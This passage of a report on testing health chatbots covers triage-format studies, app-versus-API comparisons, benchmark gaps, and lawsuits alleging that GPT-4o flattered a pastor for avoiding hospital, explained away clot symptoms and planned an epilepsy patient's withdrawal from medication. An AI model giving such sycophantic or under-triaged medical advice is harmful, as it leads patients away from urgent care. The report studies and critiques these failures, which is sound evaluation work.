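OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower made the same point publicly, telling Healthcare Brew that the test's design was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT Health's "performance in real-world scenarios". In a fuller response reported by Medical Economics, the company said the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

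Conversation might have improved the advice, but it could also have made things worse. In the Oxford trial, information went missing because people had to converse with the model. *SIM-UT* (2026), which used simulated patients to test health chatbots for users in South Africa, Kenya and India, found that some correctly identified an emergency and then backed down as the conversation went on, a failure that a single-message test can't detect.

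### The first reply: a letter against free text

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters. For their first study, they had language models generate 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models answered the scenarios under restrictions like those in the original test, and also in free text with the scenarios written as ordinary patient messages. Accuracy was 63.6% with the restrictions and 70.1% without them.

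One asthma scenario produced a much larger difference. When the models had to choose a lettered answer, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 16% of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models were right in every run in both formats.

This is strong evidence that a forced letter can misrepresent the advice a model would otherwise give. But it covers only one scenario, which was not the asthma vignette from the original test, so it can't show how often that happens. In the broader comparison of 63.6% with 70.1%, the researchers removed the restrictions and changed the hidden instructions at the same time, so either change could have raised accuracy.

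### The second reply: four formats

The second study used the original 60 vignettes and separated the changes. Six models answered each vignette in its reference variant, which described a white man and included no reassuring relative or obstacle to care. The researchers varied both the patient's message and the form of the answer:

| Patient's message | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
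|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, restrictions removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Same rewritten message | One letter and nothing else | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Here, the patient-style message answered in free text scored 3.1 percentage points below the original template and 5.7 points below the same message answered with a letter. Removing the restrictions from the original wording made almost no difference overall.

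Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept that this undermines their first conclusion. They titled an earlier version of the paper "Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure". They have since given it a more cautious title and withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage. They suggest that the two studies' results differ partly because the first study used sparser cases and changed several things at once.

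In the four emergencies, however, the form of the answer mattered a great deal. The next table shows how many responses sent the patient to the emergency room. Where it gives two numbers, the two judges disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original test | Six models, original template | Six models, patient-style message, free text | Six models, patient-style message, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
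| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

The template alone doesn't easily explain the third row. ChatGPT Health and the six models had to choose a letter in the same way, yet the six models always sent this asthma patient to the emergency room and ChatGPT Health rarely did. The model behind the product may be part of the reason, since the original team's log lists it as GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. The comparison is also uneven, because ChatGPT Health was tested on all 16 variants and the six models on only one. On the reference variants, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 25% of emergencies, which is a fairer comparison with the six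 models' 16.7% than the headline figure of 51.6%.

### Scoring prose on a four-letter scale

Unlike a letter answer, a paragraph of advice has to be interpreted to decide which letter it matches. In the second study, two language models did this, with instructions to score the main recommendation and disregard any conditions attached to it.

When the patient with ketoacidosis reported only symptoms, the typical free-text answer said this looked like ketoacidosis. It told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or there was no way to check. The scale goes straight from "within 24–48 hours" (C) to "now", with no category for "today". The judges often scored this advice as C, which counted as under-triage. Every under-triaged free-text answer to the four emergencies was scored C.

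Fraile Navarro and colleagues used keywords to estimate that 60% of the free-text answers to the patient-style messages made more urgent care conditional on information missing from the message. In 37%, the model asked the patient a direct question. A test that stops after one message has to score conditional advice as if it were final.

One physician on the team reviewed a small sample of difficult cases and considered the advice safe in 20 of 23 responses. This physician also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency room, which matters because asthma produced 28 of the original 33 errors. But the original label is based on the judgment of three physicians and published guidelines. It seems well founded for the version with rising carbon dioxide, and more open to dispute for the version that omits the measurements.

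The scoring problem also does less to explain the original result, because ChatGPT Health chose C itself from a list that spelled out "within 24–48 hours", so nobody had to interpret its prose. The problem makes the 50% under-triage in free text a poor measure of danger. Dismissing the original asthma errors on the same grounds would require evidence that ChatGPT Health would have given more urgent advice in its own words, which neither group tested.

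In a follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined three smaller, openly available models to find where the answer format takes effect. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. The classifiers worked almost perfectly while the model was processing the case, whether it would answer with a letter or in free text. They worked less well just before the model chose a letter. This suggests that a model can represent a case's urgency without fully using it to choose an answer. But the letter format lowered accuracy in only one of the three models and raised it in the other two, so it doesn't consistently understate a model's triage ability.

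### What the reply can't settle

Fraile Navarro and colleagues queried other models through the API instead of testing ChatGPT Health, and a consumer app can behave differently from the model alone. Language models judged all the free-text answers but none of the letter answers, so any bias in the judges would affect only one side of the comparison. Each format also produced a new response, so a lower score for free text could mean that the advice changed, that the judges scored it harshly, or both. The study's main statistical tests treated responses as independent, although many concerned the same cases, which probably makes the small overall differences look more certain than they are.

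The second study used only the reference variants, so it also left out the reassuring relative. A smaller test in the same paper suggests that this omission matters. With the original template, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to the emergency room in all eight variants without a reassuring remark, but in only one of the eight that included it. The original study found no such effect for ChatGPT Health in clear cases. Reassurance from relatives may therefore be a more serious problem for some models than the ChatGPT Health data suggest.

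The evidence does not support 51.6% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because that figure depends on two conditions and a four-letter answer scale. It also does not support the idea that the template caused all of the product's errors, because the asthma failure happened in the actual product and most of the other models also chose C for the symptoms-only version of that case.

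### No user to question the answer

Both groups tested the answers without users. In the formula for accepted errors, they measured how often the advice was wrong but not how often a user would accept it. They could not observe whether a user would notice that "unstable" and "within 24–48 hours" don't fit together, or would go to hospital anyway.

Ramaswamy and colleagues nevertheless told their referees that users' scepticism would not filter out under-triage errors, because patients act on advice regardless of its quality. They cited the NEJM AI study by Shekar and colleagues, but that study measured what people said they would do, not what they did. The answers it tested were also short, and none resembled a long explanation that names a danger and then plays it down.

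Such an explanation could lead patients to accept the wrong advice or to reject it. A patient who reads that speaking in full sentences is reassuring can say a sentence aloud and find that they are able to. This check would make the wrong advice more convincing, unlike the kidney check in the ibuprofen example. An explanation may also leave people with fewer questions to ask, as it did in Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment. But somebody frightened by the word "unstable" might go straight to hospital regardless of the letter.

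The template also removed follow-up questions, which might have prompted scrutiny. When a chatbot asks how long the inhaler's effect lasts, the user can see that its advice depends on the reply, whereas an answer given as a letter with a confidence score of 80% looks complete.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted replies, which they consider the most important experiment missing from this research. Such a test could show whether asking questions improves triage. Researchers would still need to show the asthma explanation to people to find out whether patients would believe it.

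## Testing the product as well as the model: ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health and the API compared

Fraile Navarro and colleagues queried their models through the API, which lets a program send thousands of questions automatically, but consumers use the app. Pu and colleagues measured how much this difference matters by sending the same 50 health questions through both.

### The same questions through the app and the API

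The questions came from patients who had written to an online medical consultation service. Pu and colleagues left out any that addressed the reader as a doctor, so the rest would be more like messages to a chatbot. They sent each question three times because a model's answers to the same question vary. Each attempt began in a new conversation, with no memories or connected records.

In April 2026, the researchers compared the API with ordinary ChatGPT for two models. GPT-5.3 Instant was then the default for all account holders, while GPT-5.4 Thinking was available to paying subscribers and could search the web. In August, they put the 50 questions to ChatGPT Health with GPT-5.3, and the Health feature activated for 42 of them. They collected 726 answers in total, 426 of them from the app.

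| Feature of the answer | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT Health | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Contains an emoji | 0.7% | 36.7% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Asks the user for information | 54.0% | 76.0% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 52.0% |
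| States a limit with "I can't" or "I cannot" | 10.0% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 42.0% | 24.7% |

With GPT-5.3, the app's answers were about 40% longer than the API's, easier to read and more heavily formatted, and they asked for information more often. With GPT-5.4, most of these differences reversed. The app's answers were still longer, but only because they included a short preamble about how ChatGPT would approach the question. Without the preamble, they averaged 380 words, 45 fewer than the API's. Researchers can't apply a standard correction to API results, because the direction of the error depends on the model.

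In only 1 of its 126 answers did ChatGPT Health limit its own role with "I can't" or "I cannot", the only wording Pu and colleagues counted as stating a limit. They would not have counted "I'm not able to diagnose this" or "please see a doctor", so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT Health left out safety advice. The difference from the API was also barely significant (*p* = 0.047), and Pu and colleagues did not adjust for the dozens of comparisons they made.

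The medical content varied less. Pu and colleagues listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to the question. They then measured the overlap between pairs of answers as the share of all items in either answer that appeared in both. With GPT-5.3, two answers from the same source overlapped by about 65% on average, and an app answer and an API answer by about 62%. Most of the variation therefore came from asking the same question again, not from switching between the app and the API. Testers who ask each question only once can easily mistake this variation for a difference between products.

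The app's and the API's answers didn't differ significantly in the levels of care they named, such as self-care or the emergency department. Their advice may still have differed, because an answer that sends someone to the emergency department can name the same levels as one that mentions it only as a last resort. Nobody marked the answers for accuracy, so the study can't show whether the app gives safer advice than the API.

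Web sources varied much more. When GPT-5.4 answered the same question twice through the same route, only 17% to 18% of the cited pages overlapped, and only 10.9% overlapped between the app and the API. Someone who checks an API answer's sources is therefore mostly checking pages that an app user wouldn't see.

Much of the difference may come from the hidden instructions that the app gives the model, since Pu and colleagues sent their API requests with none. OpenAI doesn't publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the app's settings. The comparison between ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health is less certain because the two sets of answers came about four months apart. OpenAI's release notes list no update to GPT-5.3 in that time, but an unlisted change is possible.

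### Why these differences could affect scrutiny

In earlier experiments, longer explanations raised people's confidence in answers, a warm style with emojis made people agree more often with wrong answers, and formatting and business language made reviewers less likely to flag flaws. On this evidence, users might check GPT-5.3's answers in the app less than they would check its API answers.

But the app also asked for information more often with GPT-5.3, which could have the opposite effect by showing users that the advice depends on something they haven't mentioned. Pu and colleagues counted any request for details, though, even one at the end of a long answer, where users can easily miss it. Their study included no users, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

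For the accepted-errors formula, API tests might give a reasonable estimate of how often the advice is wrong, because medical content varied relatively little. They can't measure how often users accept wrong advice, which depends partly on how the answer looks and the questions in the app.

### What memory and personalisation add

All of these tests used new conversations, but regular users have a history with the product. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit to show why this matters. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI on 22 July 2026, the day before the wider release of its health service. His allegations are unproven and concern GPT-4o in 2025, not ChatGPT Health.

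According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024 for practical questions and Bible study, then increasingly for his gut and prostate problems. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, ChatGPT advised him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers allege that these disclaimers became rarer and eventually disappeared as he used ChatGPT more.

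In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's memory so that it could draw on past conversations without the user asking it to remember anything. ChatGPT's stored memories of Winters allegedly included his belief that he should trust God more, rather than himself. Two months later he had a series of dizzy spells, one of which forced him to stop preaching mid-service. Emergency staff examined him and said he appeared stable.

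ChatGPT allegedly told a user that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in his recliner. It used sermon-like language, telling him at one point that he was "faithful in the recliner". Shortly before his collapse, he asked about tenderness in his groin. ChatGPT allegedly replied that this was probably part of his long-standing gut and pelvic sensitivity and "not something dangerous". On 13 July, he was in hospital with large blood clots in both lungs, which his doctors reportedly attributed to his lack of movement.

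OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care (Reuters, *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition*, 2026). He added that treating chatbots as the sole explanation for people's medical decisions "oversimplifies a much bigger challenge".

The complaint doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the clots. It also attributes Winters's confinement to his dizziness, which made it hard to move around. His doctors thought smaller clots might have caused some of the earlier symptoms, in which case ChatGPT may have failed to recognise an existing illness. His lawyers chose which of several hundred messages to quote. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but the messages about his collapse date from June and July, so that update can't be the whole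 explanation.

If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT's memory made its advice more personal but no safer. ChatGPT used months of information about Winters's gut and pelvis to explain a new symptom that needed urgent attention. More patient context can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing, especially when the stored history includes a diagnosis that no doctor made. One of Winters's hospital doctors wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

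Winters did challenge ChatGPT when it recommended medicines it had earlier discouraged, and it replied that his nervous system had first needed to stabilise. When he told it that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". Questioning a chatbot's reasoning may achieve little when the same chatbot supplies the answer. His wife is a registered nurse, so he had a better way to check the advice at home.

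IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes another lawsuit over advice given across several weeks. Bowen Wan's parents allege that GPT-4o planned a 25-day reduction of her epilepsy medicine to zero, and that she died two days after her last dose. OpenAI called it an "incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it had since discontinued the model. These allegations are also unproven, but a test of single messages could not detect the kind of failure alleged in either lawsuit.

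### What benchmarks measure

Developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for marking the answers. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 simulated health conversations. The model under test writes the next reply, and another model marks it against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation.

This approach lets a developer run thousands of questions on every new version, see at once whether the answers have got worse, and include emergencies that would be rare in a trial. It also avoids harm, because nobody acts on the answers. Expert marking, by contrast, is slow and inconsistent. Two physicians often differ by 30% to 40% or more in their ratings, according to Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*.

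Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that automated markers tend to favour long answers and answers from models like themselves. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, add that a model trained to prefer polished, agreeable answers may rate such answers too highly. Polish could then raise both a product's benchmark score and its users' confidence without improving the advice.

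A score also depends on which questions the benchmark contains. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks, including HealthBench. The researchers, who all work for Apple, used GPT-5.2 to classify most of the questions. Two physicians reviewed 80 of them and considered 97% of the labels reasonable.

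| What the question involved | Number | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| A child | 1,190 | 6.4% |
| An adult over 65 | 861 | 4.6% |
| Managing a chronic disease | 1,037 | 5.5% |
| Laboratory results | 981 | 5.2% |
| Text copied from a medical record | 110 | 0.6% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 73 | 0.4% |
| Self-harm | 36 | 0.2% |

Rajkomar and colleagues note that chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. That comparison isn't ideal, since people may ask chatbots about different things. KFF's finding that 19% of US adults had used AI to explain a test result or diagnosis is closer to actual use. It counts people rather than questions, but it suggests that benchmarks should include more test results and medical records.

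The percentages also depend on which benchmarks the researchers combined. About 17% of the questions came from only 857 synthetic cases about sleep and fitness data, which the researchers expanded into 3,271 prompts. The proportions in any single benchmark may differ from those in the table.

Rajkomar and colleagues classified 89% of the questions as being about adults under 65 and concluded that benchmarks assume a "standard adult". But they inferred age from clues in the question, so many of these questions probably don't state an age. Such questions could usefully test whether a model asks for missing context, if the marking gave credit for asking. If the marking favours a complete immediate answer, it may instead encourage developers to value unverified assumptions.

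About 92% of the questions were single messages. Of the 73 about suicidal thoughts, 62 came from a collection of forum posts and only nine from the benchmarks with simulated conversations or wearable data. The analysis didn't examine how models answer the questions, so it doesn't show that they do worse on the missing types.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe newer automated tests in which simulated users withhold details at first, to measure whether the model asks for them. This is closer to a real consultation than a single question is, but in the Oxford trial, neither exam-style benchmarks nor the trial's own simulated patients reliably predicted how well people would do with a model's help.

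### Why outsiders struggle to test the app

Gorijavolu and colleagues tried to find out whether consumer chatbots give different health advice to different people. They created simulated users who varied in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, and wrote conversations based partly on questionnaires about vaccination and reproductive attitudes. They report the obstacles they met but no measurements of how the advice varied.

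Factual questions tended to produce stable answers, which could hide sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users instead of correcting them. Sycophancy may appear only after a user has pushed back or asked for reassurance several times. It also matters for scrutiny because, in experiments by Cheng and colleagues cited by Gorijavolu and colleagues, a single sycophantic exchange made people surer that they were right and more trusting of the AI.

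Researchers also don't know which information about a user affects the answer. Location, cookies, subscription type or earlier conversations might influence it, and researchers can't always fully reset an account. If two simulated users receive different advice, the difference could come from any of these factors or from chance. Using the API avoids some of this uncertainty but removes the personalisation that the researchers want to study.

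Testing the app at scale can break its terms of service. Companies limit how many messages an account can send and block automated access. Researchers who get around these controls risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Even if they had full access, someone would still have to judge whether a difference in tone or emphasis is harmful when every statement is accurate.

The product may change before anyone can repeat the test. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, months before Winters sued, so an outside researcher can't test his questions on the same product. Developers can also change hidden instructions or memory without changing the model's name.

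Gorijavolu and colleagues conclude that no reliable framework for independent testing exists yet. Ramaswamy and colleagues nevertheless tested ChatGPT Health in the consumer app and found a serious failure in its asthma advice, and Pu and colleagues collected 426 app answers. Outside researchers can therefore test on a small scale with new conversations, but testing with thousands of users or months of memory is much harder.

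Gorijavolu and colleagues want companies to disclose what kinds of user information affect health answers, give each version a stable identifier and protect legitimate researchers from penalties. Pu and colleagues go further: they want regulators to make developers provide an API that reproduces the consumer product. Such an API would remove the largest practical obstacle to outside tests, though researchers would still need to study people to find out whether users accept the advice.

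### Google's staged framework and the role of regulators

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, propose testing a health product in phases. Developers would first test the base model, then the product built with it, and would continue to monitor the product after release. In every phase they would combine benchmarks, automated marking and expert review to assess accuracy, safety and usefulness.

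The tests are based on what a particular user is trying to do. For someone checking symptoms, the main risk might be that the product doesn't mention a warning sign, while for someone learning about a new diagnosis, it might be that the information is too hard to use. Each team sets its own pass marks according to the risk.

Product testing ends with a controlled release, such as a pilot, a gradual rollout or a silent trial in which the system runs without affecting anyone's care. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also recommend usability testing at this stage. A gradual rollout can reveal behaviour that designers didn't expect. OpenAI, for example, found that early users held most of their health conversations outside the space it had built for them.

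The order is sensible because cheap tests can remove obvious errors before the product reaches people. But benchmarks, automated marking and expert review all assess the answer, not what the user does with it. A product could pass all of them even if its users accepted nearly every remaining error. The framework allows usability testing to measure how often users accept errors, but doesn't require it. It is also a proposal, with no results showing that products tested this way cause less harm.

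The legal requirements for a health chatbot depend heavily on what kind of product it is. In the US, the EU and the UK, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended purpose. OpenAI's statement that its health service is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" therefore has legal importance and also serves as a warning to users, though some will use the service for those purposes anyway.

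Gorijavolu and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration can make manufacturers of certain medical devices collect safety data after a product goes on sale, and that EU rules also require monitoring. They offer these rules as a model for health chatbots but don't claim that the rules already cover them. Even if they did, collecting reports of harm might not reveal errors that users accepted, because people can't report advice they never realised was wrong.

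Lawsuits could also lead to testing. According to Reuters, Winters wants the court to pause the rollout of OpenAI's health product until third parties audit its safety. An audit that checked only the model's answers, however, would not test how users respond to them.

### A product test with planted errors

The following invented design estimates both quantities in the formula for accepted errors.

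The test begins with 500 people who already use the app for health questions. Each person works through two fictional cases, for a total of 1,000 conversations. Each case includes one decisive fact, such as kidney disease, among ordinary details about the patient's life. Participants describe the problem to the unaltered app in their own words, and clinicians who know the whole case grade the advice.

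Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, participants volunteer the decisive fact in 400, the app obtains it by asking in 300, and it never comes up in the other 300. Clinicians find wrong advice in 10 of the 700 conversations where the fact came up and 40 of the 300 where it didn't. The app's overall error rate is 5%, but four fifths of the errors come from conversations where the fact was missing. The developer would learn that asking better questions might prevent more errors than adding medical knowledge.

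The second part measures acceptance among 800 new participants. Half use the ordinary app, and half use a version that begins its advice with its main assumption, such as "This is safe only if your kidneys are healthy." Each person gets five cases with the opening message already sent, so everyone with the same case starts from the same answer. Participants can then continue the conversation, open sources or look elsewhere before choosing an action.

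Only one of the five answers is wrong, because participants might become unusually suspicious if half were wrong, as in many experiments. One in five is still well above the app's own error rate, so the test may overstate how careful people are at home. The researchers copy the wrong answers from those the app gave in the first part, because invented errors may be too easy to spot.

| Outcome | What counts | Ordinary app | Assumption stated first |
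|---|---|---|---|
| Errors accepted | Taking the action that a wrong answer recommends | 240 of 400 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Right answers rejected | Taking a different action from the one a right answer recommends | 160 of 1,600 (10%) | 208 of 1,600 (13%) |
| Sources opened | Opening a link or another website before deciding | 300 of 2,000 (15%) | 300 of 2,000 (15%) |
| Facts volunteered | Telling the app the missing fact after a wrong answer | 60 of 400 (15%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |
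| Action chosen | Choosing the right action for the patient | 1,560 of 2,000 (78.0%) | 1,568 of 2,000 (78.4%) |

The new version helped more people correct wrong answers but also turned more people away from right ones. A company that looked only at the final action would conclude that it made almost no difference. Counting the sources opened would not have shown these effects either, because participants were checking the stated assumption against what they knew about the patient.

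These results come from a test in which 20% of answers were wrong, so the researchers need to adjust them to the app's 5% error rate. Per 100 answers, users of the new version would accept 2.25 wrong answers instead of 3 (5 × 45% instead of 5 × 60%) and reject 12.35 right answers instead of 9.5 (95 × 13% instead of 95 × 10%). The new version therefore prevents 0.75 accepted errors but adds 2.85 rejected right answers. It is better only if an accepted error does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a rejected right answer, which may be true for a dangerous drug interaction but not for a mild rash.

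The figure of 3.8 is also uncertain. With these numbers, accepted errors fall by 15 percentage points, plus or minus about 7, and rejected right answers rise by 3 points, plus or minus about 2. The break-even ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12, so a real test would need more people, particularly if it reported urgent and routine cases separately.

Another group should make the same decisions using their normal sources. If 35% of them would also take the dangerous painkiller, the app isn't responsible for all of the 60% who accept its advice to take it. The researchers could also repeat the first part with accounts that contain months of conversations, some including a false diagnosis. Before any participant reads the app's answers, clinicians could check whether it uses that diagnosis to explain away new symptoms.

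The company could run this test fairly easily because it can build an altered version of its own app. Outsiders might have to use a browser extension that replaces the chatbot's answer on the screen, which could break the terms of service. The test would be most credible if the company provided the altered version and an independent team collected and published the results.

### The ethics of showing people wrong advice

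Researchers are justified in planting errors only if they can learn something they couldn't learn by grading the app's answers. Here they can, because to find out whether users accept wrong answers, they have to see how users respond to wrong answers. But a company isn't entitled to plant errors in real conversations about people's own health just because users of the ordinary app already receive wrong advice without anyone explaining the mistake afterwards.

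Using fictional patients removes the most immediate danger, but a participant might still remember reading that ibuprofen was fine and take it a month later. The researchers should therefore exclude people with the illnesses or medicines in the cases, and avoid planting errors about suicide or self-harm. They should show every participant the correct advice before the session ends and make sure they understand it. Psychologists have found that false information can continue to influence people after a correction, so the researchers should contact them again a week or two later.

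Consent is more difficult. If participants know that one answer in five is wrong, they will probably check more and make the product look safer than it is. If they don't know that any answers are wrong, they haven't agreed to the main risk. A reasonable compromise is to tell them beforehand that some of the information may be wrong and that they must not use any of it for their own health, without saying which answers are wrong or how many. This will still make some people more careful, and the researchers should accept that loss of realism. An independent ethics committee should approve the cases and be able to stop the test if follow-up shows that participants still believe the planted advice.
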